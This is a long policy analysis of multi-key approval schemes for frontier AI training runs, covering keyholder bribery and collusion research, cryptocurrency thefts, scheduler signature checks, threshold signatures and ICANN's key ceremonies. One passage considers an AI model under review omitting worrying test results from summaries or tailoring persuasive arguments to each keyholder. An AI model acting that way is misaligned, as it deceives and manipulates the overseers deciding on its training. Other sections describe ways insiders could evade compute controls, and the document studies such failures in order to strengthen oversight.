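When approvals expire, a keyholder can also obstruct the others by refusing to renew them. In the *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* design, each version of the rules might last three months, after which chips without an update lock down. A state could threaten to withhold its signature until the others gave it something. A state that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign and leave its rivals without working chips. Under the study's proposal, a majority could extend the old rules while all the states negotiate new ones. With only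 three states or blocs, though, two of them could use that power against the third.

A majority extension is less suitable for an individual run than for existing rules, because extending the rules keeps a familiar arrangement in place, while extending a run continues to train the model whose safety is in dispute. Pausing training when approval expires would be safer. The cost of idle chips would give the developer a reason to ask for renewal early.

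Developers will also want a way to start a run in an emergency. Few emergencies require a new frontier run within hours, but a company may need to repair a dangerous flaw in a model people are already using. Keyholders could approve such repairs in advance, up to a limit of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the example cluster about seven hours.

A broader override would be much riskier. If two signatures were enough in an emergency instead of three, the chance of a wrongful approval would be nearly ten times higher. The developer might also declare an emergency whenever a rival seemed close. Even a three-day override would let the example cluster pass the EU threshold. Someone other than the developer should therefore have the power to declare an emergency.

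If a single keyholder can pause a run, that power needs a limit, or it becomes a permanent veto. The pause could end after a day or two unless enough of the other keyholders confirmed it. Limiting each keyholder to one such pause per stage would prevent them from blocking the run indefinitely with repeated pauses.

### Appeals and replacements

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) compares ways for several parties to approve changes to a shared AI model. When every party had to agree and some data labels were wrong, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. These conflicts disappeared under a rule that let a veto stand only if a test house had remeasured the disputed cases. This required the parties to disclose between 1 and 13 records.

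These tests covered changes that could be checked against data, so they are only a rough guide to disputes about training. A laboratory can retest a model's hacking skills or check whether its training environment is isolated, but it cannot measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An appeal body should therefore settle disputed facts and send the request back to the keyholders. If it could approve the run itself, it would become a single keyholder with more power than the whole panel.

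Resubmissions should be limited too. Suppose a three-of-five panel has a 0.86% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run. If the developer submitted that run ten times and the keyholders judged it afresh each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 8.2%. Developers should have to show what has changed since the last refusal before they resubmit.

Seeking approval in several countries has a similar effect. If five countries each had a three-of-five panel and any one panel's approval was enough, the chance of a wrongful approval would be 4.2%. Bostrom and colleagues warn that obeying national laws can move the unilateralist's curse to the international level, where the most permissive country decides.

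Keyholders will also die, resign or lose their keys, so a scheme needs a way to replace them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that accept new instructions only when enough members of a predetermined group have authorized them. Different instructions could need approval from different people, and an update could change the rules for approving later updates. This flexibility is useful, but it could let keyholders get around the threshold. Suppose a run needs four of five signatures, but three keyholders can change the membership. Those three could replace a colleague who refuses to sign, then approve the run with the new member's signature.

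Replacing a keyholder should therefore require at least as many signatures as approving a run. It should not require every keyholder's signature, because a single lost key would then make replacement impossible. With a four-of-five requirement, the panel could replace one lost key but not two. A one-month delay before a new key became valid would also make it harder to change the panel during a dispute.

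### Who gains power

Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes concentrate power, and they also claim that shared control spreads it. These claims are compatible because starting a run and stopping one are different powers. The chief executive can no longer start a run alone, and neither can any keyholder, but the keyholders gain the power to stop other people's runs.

The number of signatures required determines how much power each keyholder has. Suppose five keyholders judge a safe run independently, and each wrongly refuses to sign 10% of the time. If all five must sign, a given keyholder's decision settles the outcome 66% of the time, because that is how often the other four all sign. In those cases, the keyholder can demand something in return for signing. One keyholder's decision settles the outcome 29% of the time if four signatures are required, and 5% of the time if three are.

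A strong veto is still useful to someone who would bear most of the harm. In tests reported in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, a change that hurt one of three parties passed under a two-out-of-three rule with the votes of the two it did not affect. A majority of states might likewise approve a run whose main dangers fell on a state that had voted against it, which gives major powers a reason to insist on a veto in an interstate scheme. This reason applies much less to keyholders on a national panel, because regulators and courts can also protect people who would be harmed.

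Any form of shared control would stop some good projects. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks who ignored their contemporaries were behind much of what people now regard as progress, but add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. A multi-key panel might resist a small company with a safer but unfamiliar training method, especially if established developers had influenced who sat on the panel. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to use government control of computing for their own ends.

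However, power over frontier training is already concentrated without such a scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if a private company built superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. By comparison, a four-of-five panel spreads power over the decision to train, although it does little to spread control of the finished model. The danger of obstruction is greatest when vetoes are permanent and nobody can challenge them. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards for government controls on computing, including judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports. Fixed terms for keyholders and published reasons for each refusal would make it harder still to use a veto for private advantage.

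## Would keyholders judge independently or collude?

If three of five keyholders must approve a training run, and each independently makes the mistake of approving 10% of dangerous runs, only 0.86% of dangerous runs get through. That independence could fail in four ways. A developer could bribe some of the keyholders. A shared superior could press them to sign. They could approve out of habit, each trusting the others to have read the file. Or the same false information could mislead all of them, even if they read the file carefully.

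Suppose that in one case out of five, all five keyholders rely on the same summary or defer to the same colleague, and so share one opinion. That opinion is wrong 10% of the time, and when it is wrong they all sign. In the other cases they judge independently. The chance of a wrongful approval is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.86%, or about 2.7%, roughly three times the original 0.86%. With the same assumed costs of disasters and delays as before, the expected cost of mistakes rises from $26 million per request to about $81 million.

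Engineers call this common-cause failure, and requiring more signatures does little to prevent it. Under a five-of-five rule, the chance of a wrongful approval would still be 2%, all of which would come from the shared opinion, and the panel would refuse 35% of safe runs. It would be better to keep three signatures and make the keyholders more independent. If they shared an opinion in only one case out of twenty, wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals would each fall to 1.3%.

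### Buying a keyholder

The standard economic account of supervisors who take bribes is Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent wants the principal to believe the work was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that it was easy and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but cannot invent it, so the agent may pay him to say he found nothing. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the supervisor for revealing the proof at least as much as the agent would pay him to hide it.

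In a training decision, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent and the keyholder is the supervisor. Suppose a keyholder finds proof that the training environment isn't properly isolated, and reporting it would idle a 100,000-chip cluster for a week. The developer would lose $33.6 million, so it could offer the keyholder up to that amount to stay silent. No regulator will pay a $33.6 million bonus for a refusal, and a bonus of any size would tempt keyholders to refuse safe runs. Preventing collusion therefore has to depend mostly on the threat of prosecution or a ruined career.

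The developer may not need to offer a bribe to get a keyholder's approval. A keyholder who owns $5 million of the developer's shares gains $100,000 if an approval raises the price by 2%. An auditor who hopes for another contract also has a financial reason to approve. In both cases, the keyholder's normal income already includes the side payment in Tirole's model.

A developer could also pay a keyholder before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money in advance and stops monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this danger when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. For a keyholder, the advance payment might be a consulting contract signed a year before the request, after which the keyholder never looks closely enough to find a problem.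 Keyholders have less excuse for not looking closely if the file they review is short and well organized.

Having several keyholders makes a corrupt deal more expensive, but how much more depends on whether they share what they find. The developer needs to bribe three people out of five if each keeps the evidence private, but has to silence everyone who has proof if any of them can show it to the rest. Each keyholder should therefore be able to send evidence to the whole panel without going through the developer.

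Payment does the most harm when it depends on the decision. In *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016), two people competed for a prize, and both could bribe the referee who picked the winner. Bribes distorted the referee's judgement when she could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when she kept both. A keyholder's fee should therefore be the same for approval and refusal. It should also come from a body other than the developer, because a developer who pays a fixed fee this year can still decline to renew it.

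### Two officials and one bribe

Many organizations require two people to approve a sensitive decision, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. The OECD and Transparency International recommend it as a safeguard against corruption. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) found no existing theory or data to support that advice, so he tested the principle on 192 people in Munich.

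In his game, a briber could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or pay 4 units to give the briber a favour worth 16. The favour cost the public 24 units, which the experimenter took from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

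Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for one minute. The honest option then won unless both officials wanted the corrupt one, so either could veto corruption.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full tripled bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, both would have gone along with the briber about 6% of the time. Pairs returned the favour for a large bribe more reliably than individuals did, which made bribery more profitable. According to Schickora, talk of profit crowded out concern for the public in the pairs' messages.

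*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of participants playing officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who could not. Without chat, each official accepted 50% of bribes and both accepted 25% of the time, the rate expected if they decided independently. With chat, individual acceptance barely changed, at 52%, but both officials accepted 41% of the time. They also both refused more often, 38% of the time instead of 25%. Talking seems to have made the officials agree more often without making them individually more willing to take bribes. The study was a student seminar project with 177 participants who received snacks instead of cash, so it is weak evidence by itself.

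Other experiments fit the same pattern. Horten describes one in Germany and China in which groups of three could talk, and sharing decisions did not reduce bribery. In another, by Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch, two potential bribers had to agree on a bribe and could not talk. Adding the second person made no difference when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. That experiment tested people who offer bribes, so it is a less direct guide to keyholders, who would receive them. *Communication increases collaborative corruption*, from CIBP, a research centre at Aarhus University, describes two experiments in which casual conversation unrelated to the task increased joint dishonesty.

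Keyholders should each submit a decision, with reasons, before they talk to one another. They still need to talk afterwards, because one of them may have noticed a danger that the others missed. A record of the first decisions and the discussion would show who changed their mind and why.

### Shared profit and long partnerships

People may also cheat together without a briber. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) put participants in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second saw that number, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise neither got anything. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time over the 20 rounds, but the 20 pairs in this version reported matches 81.5% of the time. Half of the second players claimed a match in every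 round.

People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time, so working with a partner increased dishonesty. Paying the second player a flat €1 whatever happened cut reported matches to about 42%, even though the first player still gained from them. Fixing the first player's pay instead had a similar effect. Removing one player's stake therefore made the pair much more honest, but not completely. This is the best experimental support for barring keyholders from owning shares in the developer. A second experiment, with 236 people in Britain, also found fewer matches with flat pay.

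Dishonest partners also encouraged each other. In all five pairs where the first player reported a six every time, the second claimed a match every time, compared with only 5 of the 15 pairs where the first player was less blatant. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, also found that people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased as a task went on.

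None of these games closely resembles a decision about a training run. The players knew the honest answer and chose whether to give it. A keyholder will seldom know that a run is dangerous, and one who would profit from approval can sincerely come to believe it is safe. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of shared profit and private conversation than about how often keyholders would cheat. Leib and colleagues found less dishonesty in field studies than in laboratories, and less when lies harmed third parties. Both findings are encouraging, the second because a dangerous run mostly harms outsiders. But they also found more dishonesty when the financial incentives were high, and a frontier run involves far more money than any experiment.

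Because lying grows as partners get used to each other, rotating the keyholders should help. Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004) tested this with a bribery game that Schickora's was partly based on. When bribers faced a new official each round instead of the same one, bribes fell by almost half and the harmful decisions they bought fell by two-thirds. Bribers can't sue over a broken promise, so they have to trust the official, and strangers have had no time to build that trust. Rotation isn't a complete solution, though, because Horten also reshuffled her groups every round and chat still increased joint acceptance.

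Leniency for informants weakens the same trust. In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing when they come forward. A keyholder who had taken a developer's money could then report the deal and be forgiven, and everyone else involved would have to worry that he might.

### Several keys under one superior

Under a three-of-five rule, a chief executive can get the three signatures he needs without bribing anyone if the head of safety, an internal auditor and a research director all report to him. He can tell them late on a Friday that a rival is three weeks ahead and that he expects an answer by Monday. If all three sign despite any private doubts, he has in effect made the decision alone.

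None of the bribery games included a superior who could dismiss the players, so they provide little evidence about how the threat of dismissal would affect keyholders. Most of the evidence comes from real organizations. For example, the Air Force's discharge of Major Hering gave other officers a reason not to ask questions like his.

Several keys can also come under one organization's control by accident. In March 2022, thieves took more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. A separate organization ran a fifth, but in November 2021 it allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to help the network cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled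 the permission, so the thieves got all five signatures they needed by breaking into Sky Mavis.

On paper, Ronin's rule required at least two organizations to approve, but in practice one was enough. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not make a withdrawal. Ronin then raised its threshold to eight signatures, which was sensible, but the more basic error was counting keys instead of the organizations that could use them.

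Ronin is technically closer to an AI approval scheme than any of the laboratory games, because it used digital signatures and faced real attackers. It shows how temporary arrangements can undo a threshold. An auditor might let the developer store the auditor's key during an office move, or a short-staffed regulator might let the auditor sign on its behalf. To prevent this, each key should belong to a different organization, and any permission to sign for someone else should expire automatically. Keyholders should also get an alert, on a device that the developer doesn't manage, whenever someone uses their key.

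Having keyholders work for separate employers also addresses pressure from the executive, but not from a government that can pressure a regulator, an auditor and a university at once. Keeping first decisions secret helps in that case, because an official who wants to punish a refusal must first find out who refused, and a keyholder who has already submitted written reasons has to explain any later change of mind.

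### Signing without checking

To catch mistakes, many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. In the studies that reported compliance, nurses made the required check for 52% to 97% of doses. None of the 13 studies measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

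A large observational study suggests why the benefit is hard to find. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, where rules required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently for only 36 of those 3,563 doses (1%). For 92.5% of them, the first nurse passed on information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. The rest got an incomplete check or none.

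Where the rule required a double check, checked doses were not significantly less likely to contain an error, although the comparison group was only 231 doses. Where the check was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. Careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for one, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

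This evidence counts against compulsory checking as hospitals usually practise it, but it tells us very little about independent checking, which rarely took place. A keyholder who reads the developer's safety case and then a colleague's approving note is in the same position as a nurse who hears the answer before doing the calculation. Keyholders could have more time than nurses, who check many doses in a shift, because they might see only a handful of large requests a year and could spend several days on each. But they have no equivalent of the prescription that a nurse can compare a dose with.

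Adding checkers may make each of them less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made this argument about nuclear facilities, where adding guards was the obvious response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards could make a facility less secure. A new guard might be working for the enemy, guards might slacken because they expect colleagues to stay alert, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks.

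A k-of-n threshold deals with part of Sagan's concern about traitors, since one malicious keyholder cannot start a run, but one could still leak the file. If each keyholder has a 1% chance of being a spy, a panel of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a panel of seven has a 6.8% chance. This is a reason to give different keyholders different parts of the most sensitive material.

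Sagan's point about slackening is more serious for a panel, because five careless keyholders can do worse than one careful one. The developer could also take more risks because it trusts the panel. A three-of-five panel whose members all share one opinion in a fifth of cases cuts the rate of wrongful approvals from 10% with a single keyholder to 2.7%. But if the developer relaxed its own checks and dangerous requests became four times as common, dangerous runs would get through more often than with a single keyholder. Sagan's argument shows how redundancy can fail but not how often, so it is a reason to watch for these effects rather than to rely on one keyholder.

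Giving each keyholder a separate job would make it harder to rely on colleagues. One could examine the protection against theft, another the capability tests and a third the isolation of the training environment. Each would sign a written judgement on their part but still decide on the whole run. There is little direct evidence that recording reasons improves such decisions. But Leib and colleagues conclude that people lie less when they care about appearing honest, and having to sign an explanation that others will later read should strengthen that motive.

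A regulator could test whether keyholders are paying attention by occasionally sending the panel a realistic request that it ought to refuse, such as one that omits a failed test or declares far less computation than the reserved chips could perform. The cluster would ignore any signatures on these planted requests. If a keyholder refused 30 of them in a row, the regulator could be about 95% confident that this keyholder wrongly approves fewer than 10% of similar requests. The regulator could then rely on a measured error rate instead of an assumed one, at least for the kinds of danger that somebody knows how to imitate.

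The same tests can reveal shared mistakes. If five keyholders each erred independently 10% of the time, three or more of them would approve the same bad file about once in 117 tests. If that happened in two of 20 tests, the keyholders would probably be less careful than assumed or share a source of error. Thirty tests are a lot for a panel that sees a few real requests a year, so the regulator might need to pool results from several panels. The test files would also have to look real, because keyholders who can recognize a test will read it more carefully than a real request.

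### One false picture for every keyholder

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how a careful approval procedure can fail when all the signers rely on the same software. Several people, including the chief executive, had to approve transfers from one of the exchange's main wallets. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had altered the web software, supplied by a company called Safe, that the signers used to view transactions. It displayed a routine transfer, but the data they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI (2025), in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

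The thieves obtained genuine signatures without stealing a key or bribing anyone. A fourth or fifth signer using the same software would probably have signed too. An attacker could deceive keyholders in the same way, by showing them a four-week run with an isolated network while they signed a job with a much higher limit and an internet connection. Each keyholder therefore needs a device that independently displays what the signature covers, ideally with software from a different supplier. Unlike a transfer of money, a training run lasts for months, so someone who compares the running job with the approved description can still stop it.

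A correct display would not help if the file were misleading. AI makes this more likely because a model can write the safety case, summarize the test results and answer the keyholders' questions. If the summary leaves out one worrying test, all five keyholders may miss it. Their reviews will also share many blind spots if they each ask the same AI model to look for problems in the file, even if nobody lies or colludes.

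A model might also argue for approval. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A keyholder with technical training and several days to think should be harder to sway than someone listening to a charity appeal. But the model may know the file much better than the keyholder, and it could tailor a different argument to each member of the panel. How well expert reviewers would resist is still unknown.

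Keyholders could reduce the risk by writing down their own view of the main test results before they read any AI summary. They should use AI tools from different developers. No keyholder should be able to communicate privately with the model under review, and if keyholders question it, the whole panel should see the exchange.

Separate evidence protects against human deception as well. The auditor could inspect the training environment in person while an outside scientist reruns a sample of the tests and the regulator gets electricity readings directly from the data centre. A false summary would have to agree with three sources that its author doesn't control. This would cost more than sending everyone the same document, and the keyholders would sometimes get conflicting evidence, which would be a good reason to hold the run until somebody had explained the conflict.

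## Can software and data-centre controls enforce the rule?

Software can make a cluster refuse training jobs that lack enough signatures, and large technology companies already run similar checks on other kinds of software. Such a check can stop a rogue employee or a thief with one stolen login. It gives much less protection against the organization that runs the cluster, because its administrators can usually switch the check off.

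### From request to running cluster

A training job goes through several systems before any chip starts work.

1. Engineers write the training program and a configuration file that lists the data, the settings and the number of chips.
2. They submit the job, and a login service checks who they are. On the research platform in *Accelerated Cloud for Artificial Intelligence (ACAI)* (2024), this service is the only part that users can reach directly.
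3. A scheduler, the software that decides what runs on a cluster and when, puts the job in a queue. The scheduler in *Kant* (2025), designed for large AI clusters, first checks whether the job fits a quota.
4. The scheduler then checks whether enough chips are free. A large training job needs all its chips at once, so it waits until they are all available.
5. The scheduler assigns the chips, the network connects them, and a launcher starts the program on every machine.
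6. Monitoring software tracks the job, and electricity meters record how much power the building uses.

The best place for a signature check is between steps 3 and 4. The scheduler already holds back jobs that exceed a quota, and it could hold back unsigned jobs too. It has not yet reserved chips for the job at that point, so other jobs could use them in the meantime.

The scheduler could also leave the decision to a separate approval service. *Fine-Grained Authorization for Job and Resource Management* described such a design in 2003 for computers shared between institutions. The job manager queried an authorization service before it started or cancelled a job.

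Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a close equivalent that the company uses to control what runs on Borg, the system that assigns work to its machines. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most code. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a runnable program and signs a record of what went into it. When someone submits the job, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy and refuses to start it if it doesn't comply, even if that person has permission to run it. To turn this into a multi-key rule, Google would have to require several keyholders to sign any job above a certain size.

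### What the keyholders sign

A keyholder's device cannot process all the code and data for a frontier run, so software computes cryptographic hashes of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the original. The keyholders would sign a short document containing the hashes and limits on the run.

| Part of the approval | Example | What it prevents |
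|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the code and configuration | A string of 64 characters | Swapping in another program after approval |
| Fingerprints of the data and the starting model | Two more strings | Training on different data, or continuing from a model the keyholders haven't seen |
| Cluster and number of chips | One named cluster, 100,000 chips | Using the approval somewhere else |
| Computation budget | 5×10²⁵ FLOP | Training for longer than agreed |
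| Expiry date | 20 days after signing | Saving up approvals for later |
| Serial number | Valid once | Using one approval for two runs |

The keyholders may approve a smaller compute budget than the developer requested. *Execution Envelopes* (2026) proposes a standard job request that records what the user requested and what the system granted as separate entries. A developer might request 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and the keyholders might grant a tenth of that for the first stage. The proposal comes with sample files but no working system.

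Schedulers count chip-hours, so the cluster has to convert the FLOP budget into chip-hours. On the example cluster of 100,000 chips running at 40% of capacity, 5×10²⁵ FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours. If engineers then raised utilization to 50%, the same chip-hours would give them 6.25×10²⁵ FLOP. The keyholders should therefore base the conversion on the highest utilization the developer could plausibly reach.

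A developer could also split a large run into small jobs. If jobs below 10²⁴ FLOP needed no signatures, a hundred jobs just under that limit, run in sequence, would add up to almost 10²⁶ FLOP. To prevent this, the scheduler has to record which saved model each job starts from and add up the computation along the whole chain. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a partial solution: a prototype that fingerprints a job's model, data and settings and signs a record that outsiders can check. The prototype handles only simple models and documents training without authorizing it, but an auditor could compare such a record with what the keyholders signed.

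The most awkward practical problem is that engineers keep changing the code. Every bug fix changes the fingerprint, so a run of several months could need new signatures many times. Google exempts iterative machine-learning development from human review before deployment, because it found that such review does not suit this work, and uses other controls instead. Its system is therefore weaker evidence for training runs than for ordinary software. A workable approval might let two engineers authorize a fix that leaves the data, budget and training method unchanged, provided they report it to the keyholders. Software can confirm that the data and budget are unchanged, but a person has to judge whether the method is.

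### Separate signatures, shared secrets and threshold signatures

The simplest way to count approvals is for the cluster to check a separate signature from each keyholder.

Secret sharing instead splits one key into pieces. The best-known method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose the key is 5, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers start again from 0 at 17, and 20 becomes 3. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. The three keyholders receive one point each: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14).

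Any two points determine the line. The first two give a slope of 11 − 8 = 3 and a key of 8 − 3 = 5, and the other pairs give the same result. One point alone gives no information about the key. A keyholder who has only (1, 8) cannot rule out a key of 12, because the line 12 + 13x also passes through that point (12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17). Real systems replace 17 with a number dozens of digits long, and a three-of-five scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

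The weakness of secret sharing is that somebody has to reassemble the key to use it, so one computer briefly holds the whole key. An administrator or thief who copies it at that moment can sign alone afterwards.

Threshold signatures avoid this. Each keyholder uses a share to produce a partial signature, and software combines the partial signatures without ever computing the key. In a toy version, a signature is the key multiplied by the job's fingerprint. If the key is 5 and the fingerprint is 4, the correct signature is 5×4 = 20, or 3 modulo 17. The first keyholder, whose share is 8, computes 8×4 = 32, or 15 modulo 17. The second, whose share is 11, computes 11×4 = 44, or 10 modulo 17. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 2×15 − 10 = 20, or 3 modulo 17, which is the correct signature.

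The toy version is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by the fingerprint to get the key. Real schemes use operations that are practically impossible to reverse. In some of them, the keyholders create their shares jointly, so no dealer knows the key at the start.

For a panel of five, separate signatures are probably better because they are simpler and record who agreed. A typical threshold signature looks the same whichever keyholders took part. That could protect them when a government might punish those who approved or refused, but the panel would then need another record to hold its members accountable.

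### Two-person controls at technology companies

A developer could buy some of the parts for a multi-key rule, since companies already sell controls that require a second person's approval. In April 2024, Google announced such a control for sensitive changes in its Workspace office software, such as turning off multi-factor authentication, according to IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024). Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes a similar control for the company's data-storage service, meant to stop an attacker with one hijacked administrator account from locking customers out of their data. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization* lets customers require valid signatures before software runs on their own clusters.

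These products are good evidence that companies can build and use such controls. But the makers' descriptions don't include how many bad requests approvers caught or let through, so it's hard to judge from them how often the controls stop an attack.

Anthropic's control over model weights is a closer example. It requires a physical security key and a second person's approval. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did not design this set of protections to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Many engineers who launch frontier runs would fit that definition. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

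### The keys to the internet's address book

ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, has used a threshold scheme with outside keyholders to protect the root key since 2010. The root key lets computers detect forged entries at the top level of the domain name system. It stays inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key.

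The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, requires three of seven outside officers to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each officer's smart card is kept in a deposit box at the facility. The box opens only with both the officer's key and a guard key held by the staff member who runs the ceremony, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). For disaster recovery, seven outsiders hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can restore it. Every year they must prove they still have their shares.

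IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year and had reached number 58 by July 2025. No misuse of the root key appears to be publicly known. The officers check seals, serial numbers and a script, so their work is more like a launch crew's than a training panel's. Theirs is a strong record for keeping a key safe, but it is little evidence of how well a panel would judge risk.

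The first of the scheme's two difficult tests in 2020 came in February, when the lock on a safe failed just before a ceremony. A locksmith drilled for two days, and the ceremony took place three days late, as a keyholder recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). It went ahead only because three keyholders could extend their trip.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the keyholders at home. InfoQ (2020) reported that one option was for ICANN staff to force open the deposit boxes, possibly with a locksmith. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the keyholders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes the compromise. Keyholders sent their credentials to different ICANN employees in Los Angeles and took part by video. The team signed nine months of material instead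 of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year. IANA had amended its policy on April 7, about two weeks before the ceremony, to allow signing that far ahead.

For one ceremony, employees of a single organization held enough credentials to use the key. The cards' PIN would not have stopped them, because the current published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. ICANN's decision was reasonable because it acted openly and with its board's approval, and a lapse in signing would have disrupted the internet. But the decision shows that the quorum depends heavily on the restraint of the organization that owns the building and writes the rules. A panel authorizing training runs would have less reason to make such an exception, because a run can usually be delayed.

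### Administrators who can switch off the check

A signature check on a training cluster has the same weakness. Google lets engineers override its check with an emergency flag when a service is down. The flag alerts the central security team and saves a copy of the code. In rare cases, a service's policy can turn the check off entirely. Google also rechecks running jobs at least once a day, but if it finds a violation, it warns the job's owners rather than automatically stopping the job.

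These choices suit an email service, where a long outage may do more harm than a few hours of unreviewed code. A cluster for frontier training should have the opposite default, with an emergency flag that can stop any job but start only pre-approved repairs.

Without a strong culture of auditing, emergency access can also become routine and audits can become a formality, according to *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers.

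Administrators may not need the emergency flag, because someone with full control of the machines could start the training program by hand, without using the scheduler. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the data and saved models and releasing the decryption keys only to approved jobs. Borg similarly gives each approved job a credential that the job needs to reach other services. The network could also keep small groups of machines disconnected from each other until the approval service allowed them to connect. An insider would then have to defeat the scheduler, the storage system and the network, which different teams could run.

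The rule itself needs the same protection. Someone who can add a public key to the cluster's list, or change "three of five" to "one of five", doesn't need to forge a signature. Google puts policy changes through code review like any other change. On a training cluster, these changes should also need the keyholders' signatures.

Even with these protections, the teams that run the systems all report to the same chief executive. An outsider therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer's software, such as electricity readings. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. If each chip in the example cluster needed one kilowatt, including cooling, the cluster would use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Readings that high would be hard to reconcile with a scheduler report that the cluster was idle.

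Power readings cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. A developer that replaced an approved job with an unapproved one of the same size would produce much the same readings.

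### Developer, cloud provider or outside custodian

A developer that runs the check itself can set it up quickly and keep its secrets, but it can also switch the check off. A cloud provider is in a better position to refuse an unauthorized run, because its staff control the machines the developer rents. Providers already keep billing records of the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours and the network connections, so they could enforce a computation budget without seeing the customer's code.

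Sastry and colleagues point out that providers have a profit motive to grant too much access. They suggest that regulation should determine who gets access and providers should only carry out the decision. In a multi-key scheme, the provider would check the keyholders' signatures but would have no vote.

Cloud providers can't enforce the rule on developers who train in their own data centres, and a provider such as Google, which also develops frontier models, would be policing itself. Each provider sees only its own customers' usage, so a customer who reached the limit at one could continue at another unless the providers shared their records or each approval named a single cluster.

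An outside custodian, such as a nonprofit or a public agency, could run the approval service on its own equipment in a locked room at the data centre. This would suit developers who own their clusters. But the developer would still control the building and could disconnect the custodian's equipment, so the custodian would need to hold something the job cannot run without, such as the decryption keys for saved models. Even then, a developer could copy a model while an approved job had it decrypted, and continue training the copy elsewhere. The custodian would probably notice if its equipment went offline, but it could not prevent the run without chips that check for permission themselves.

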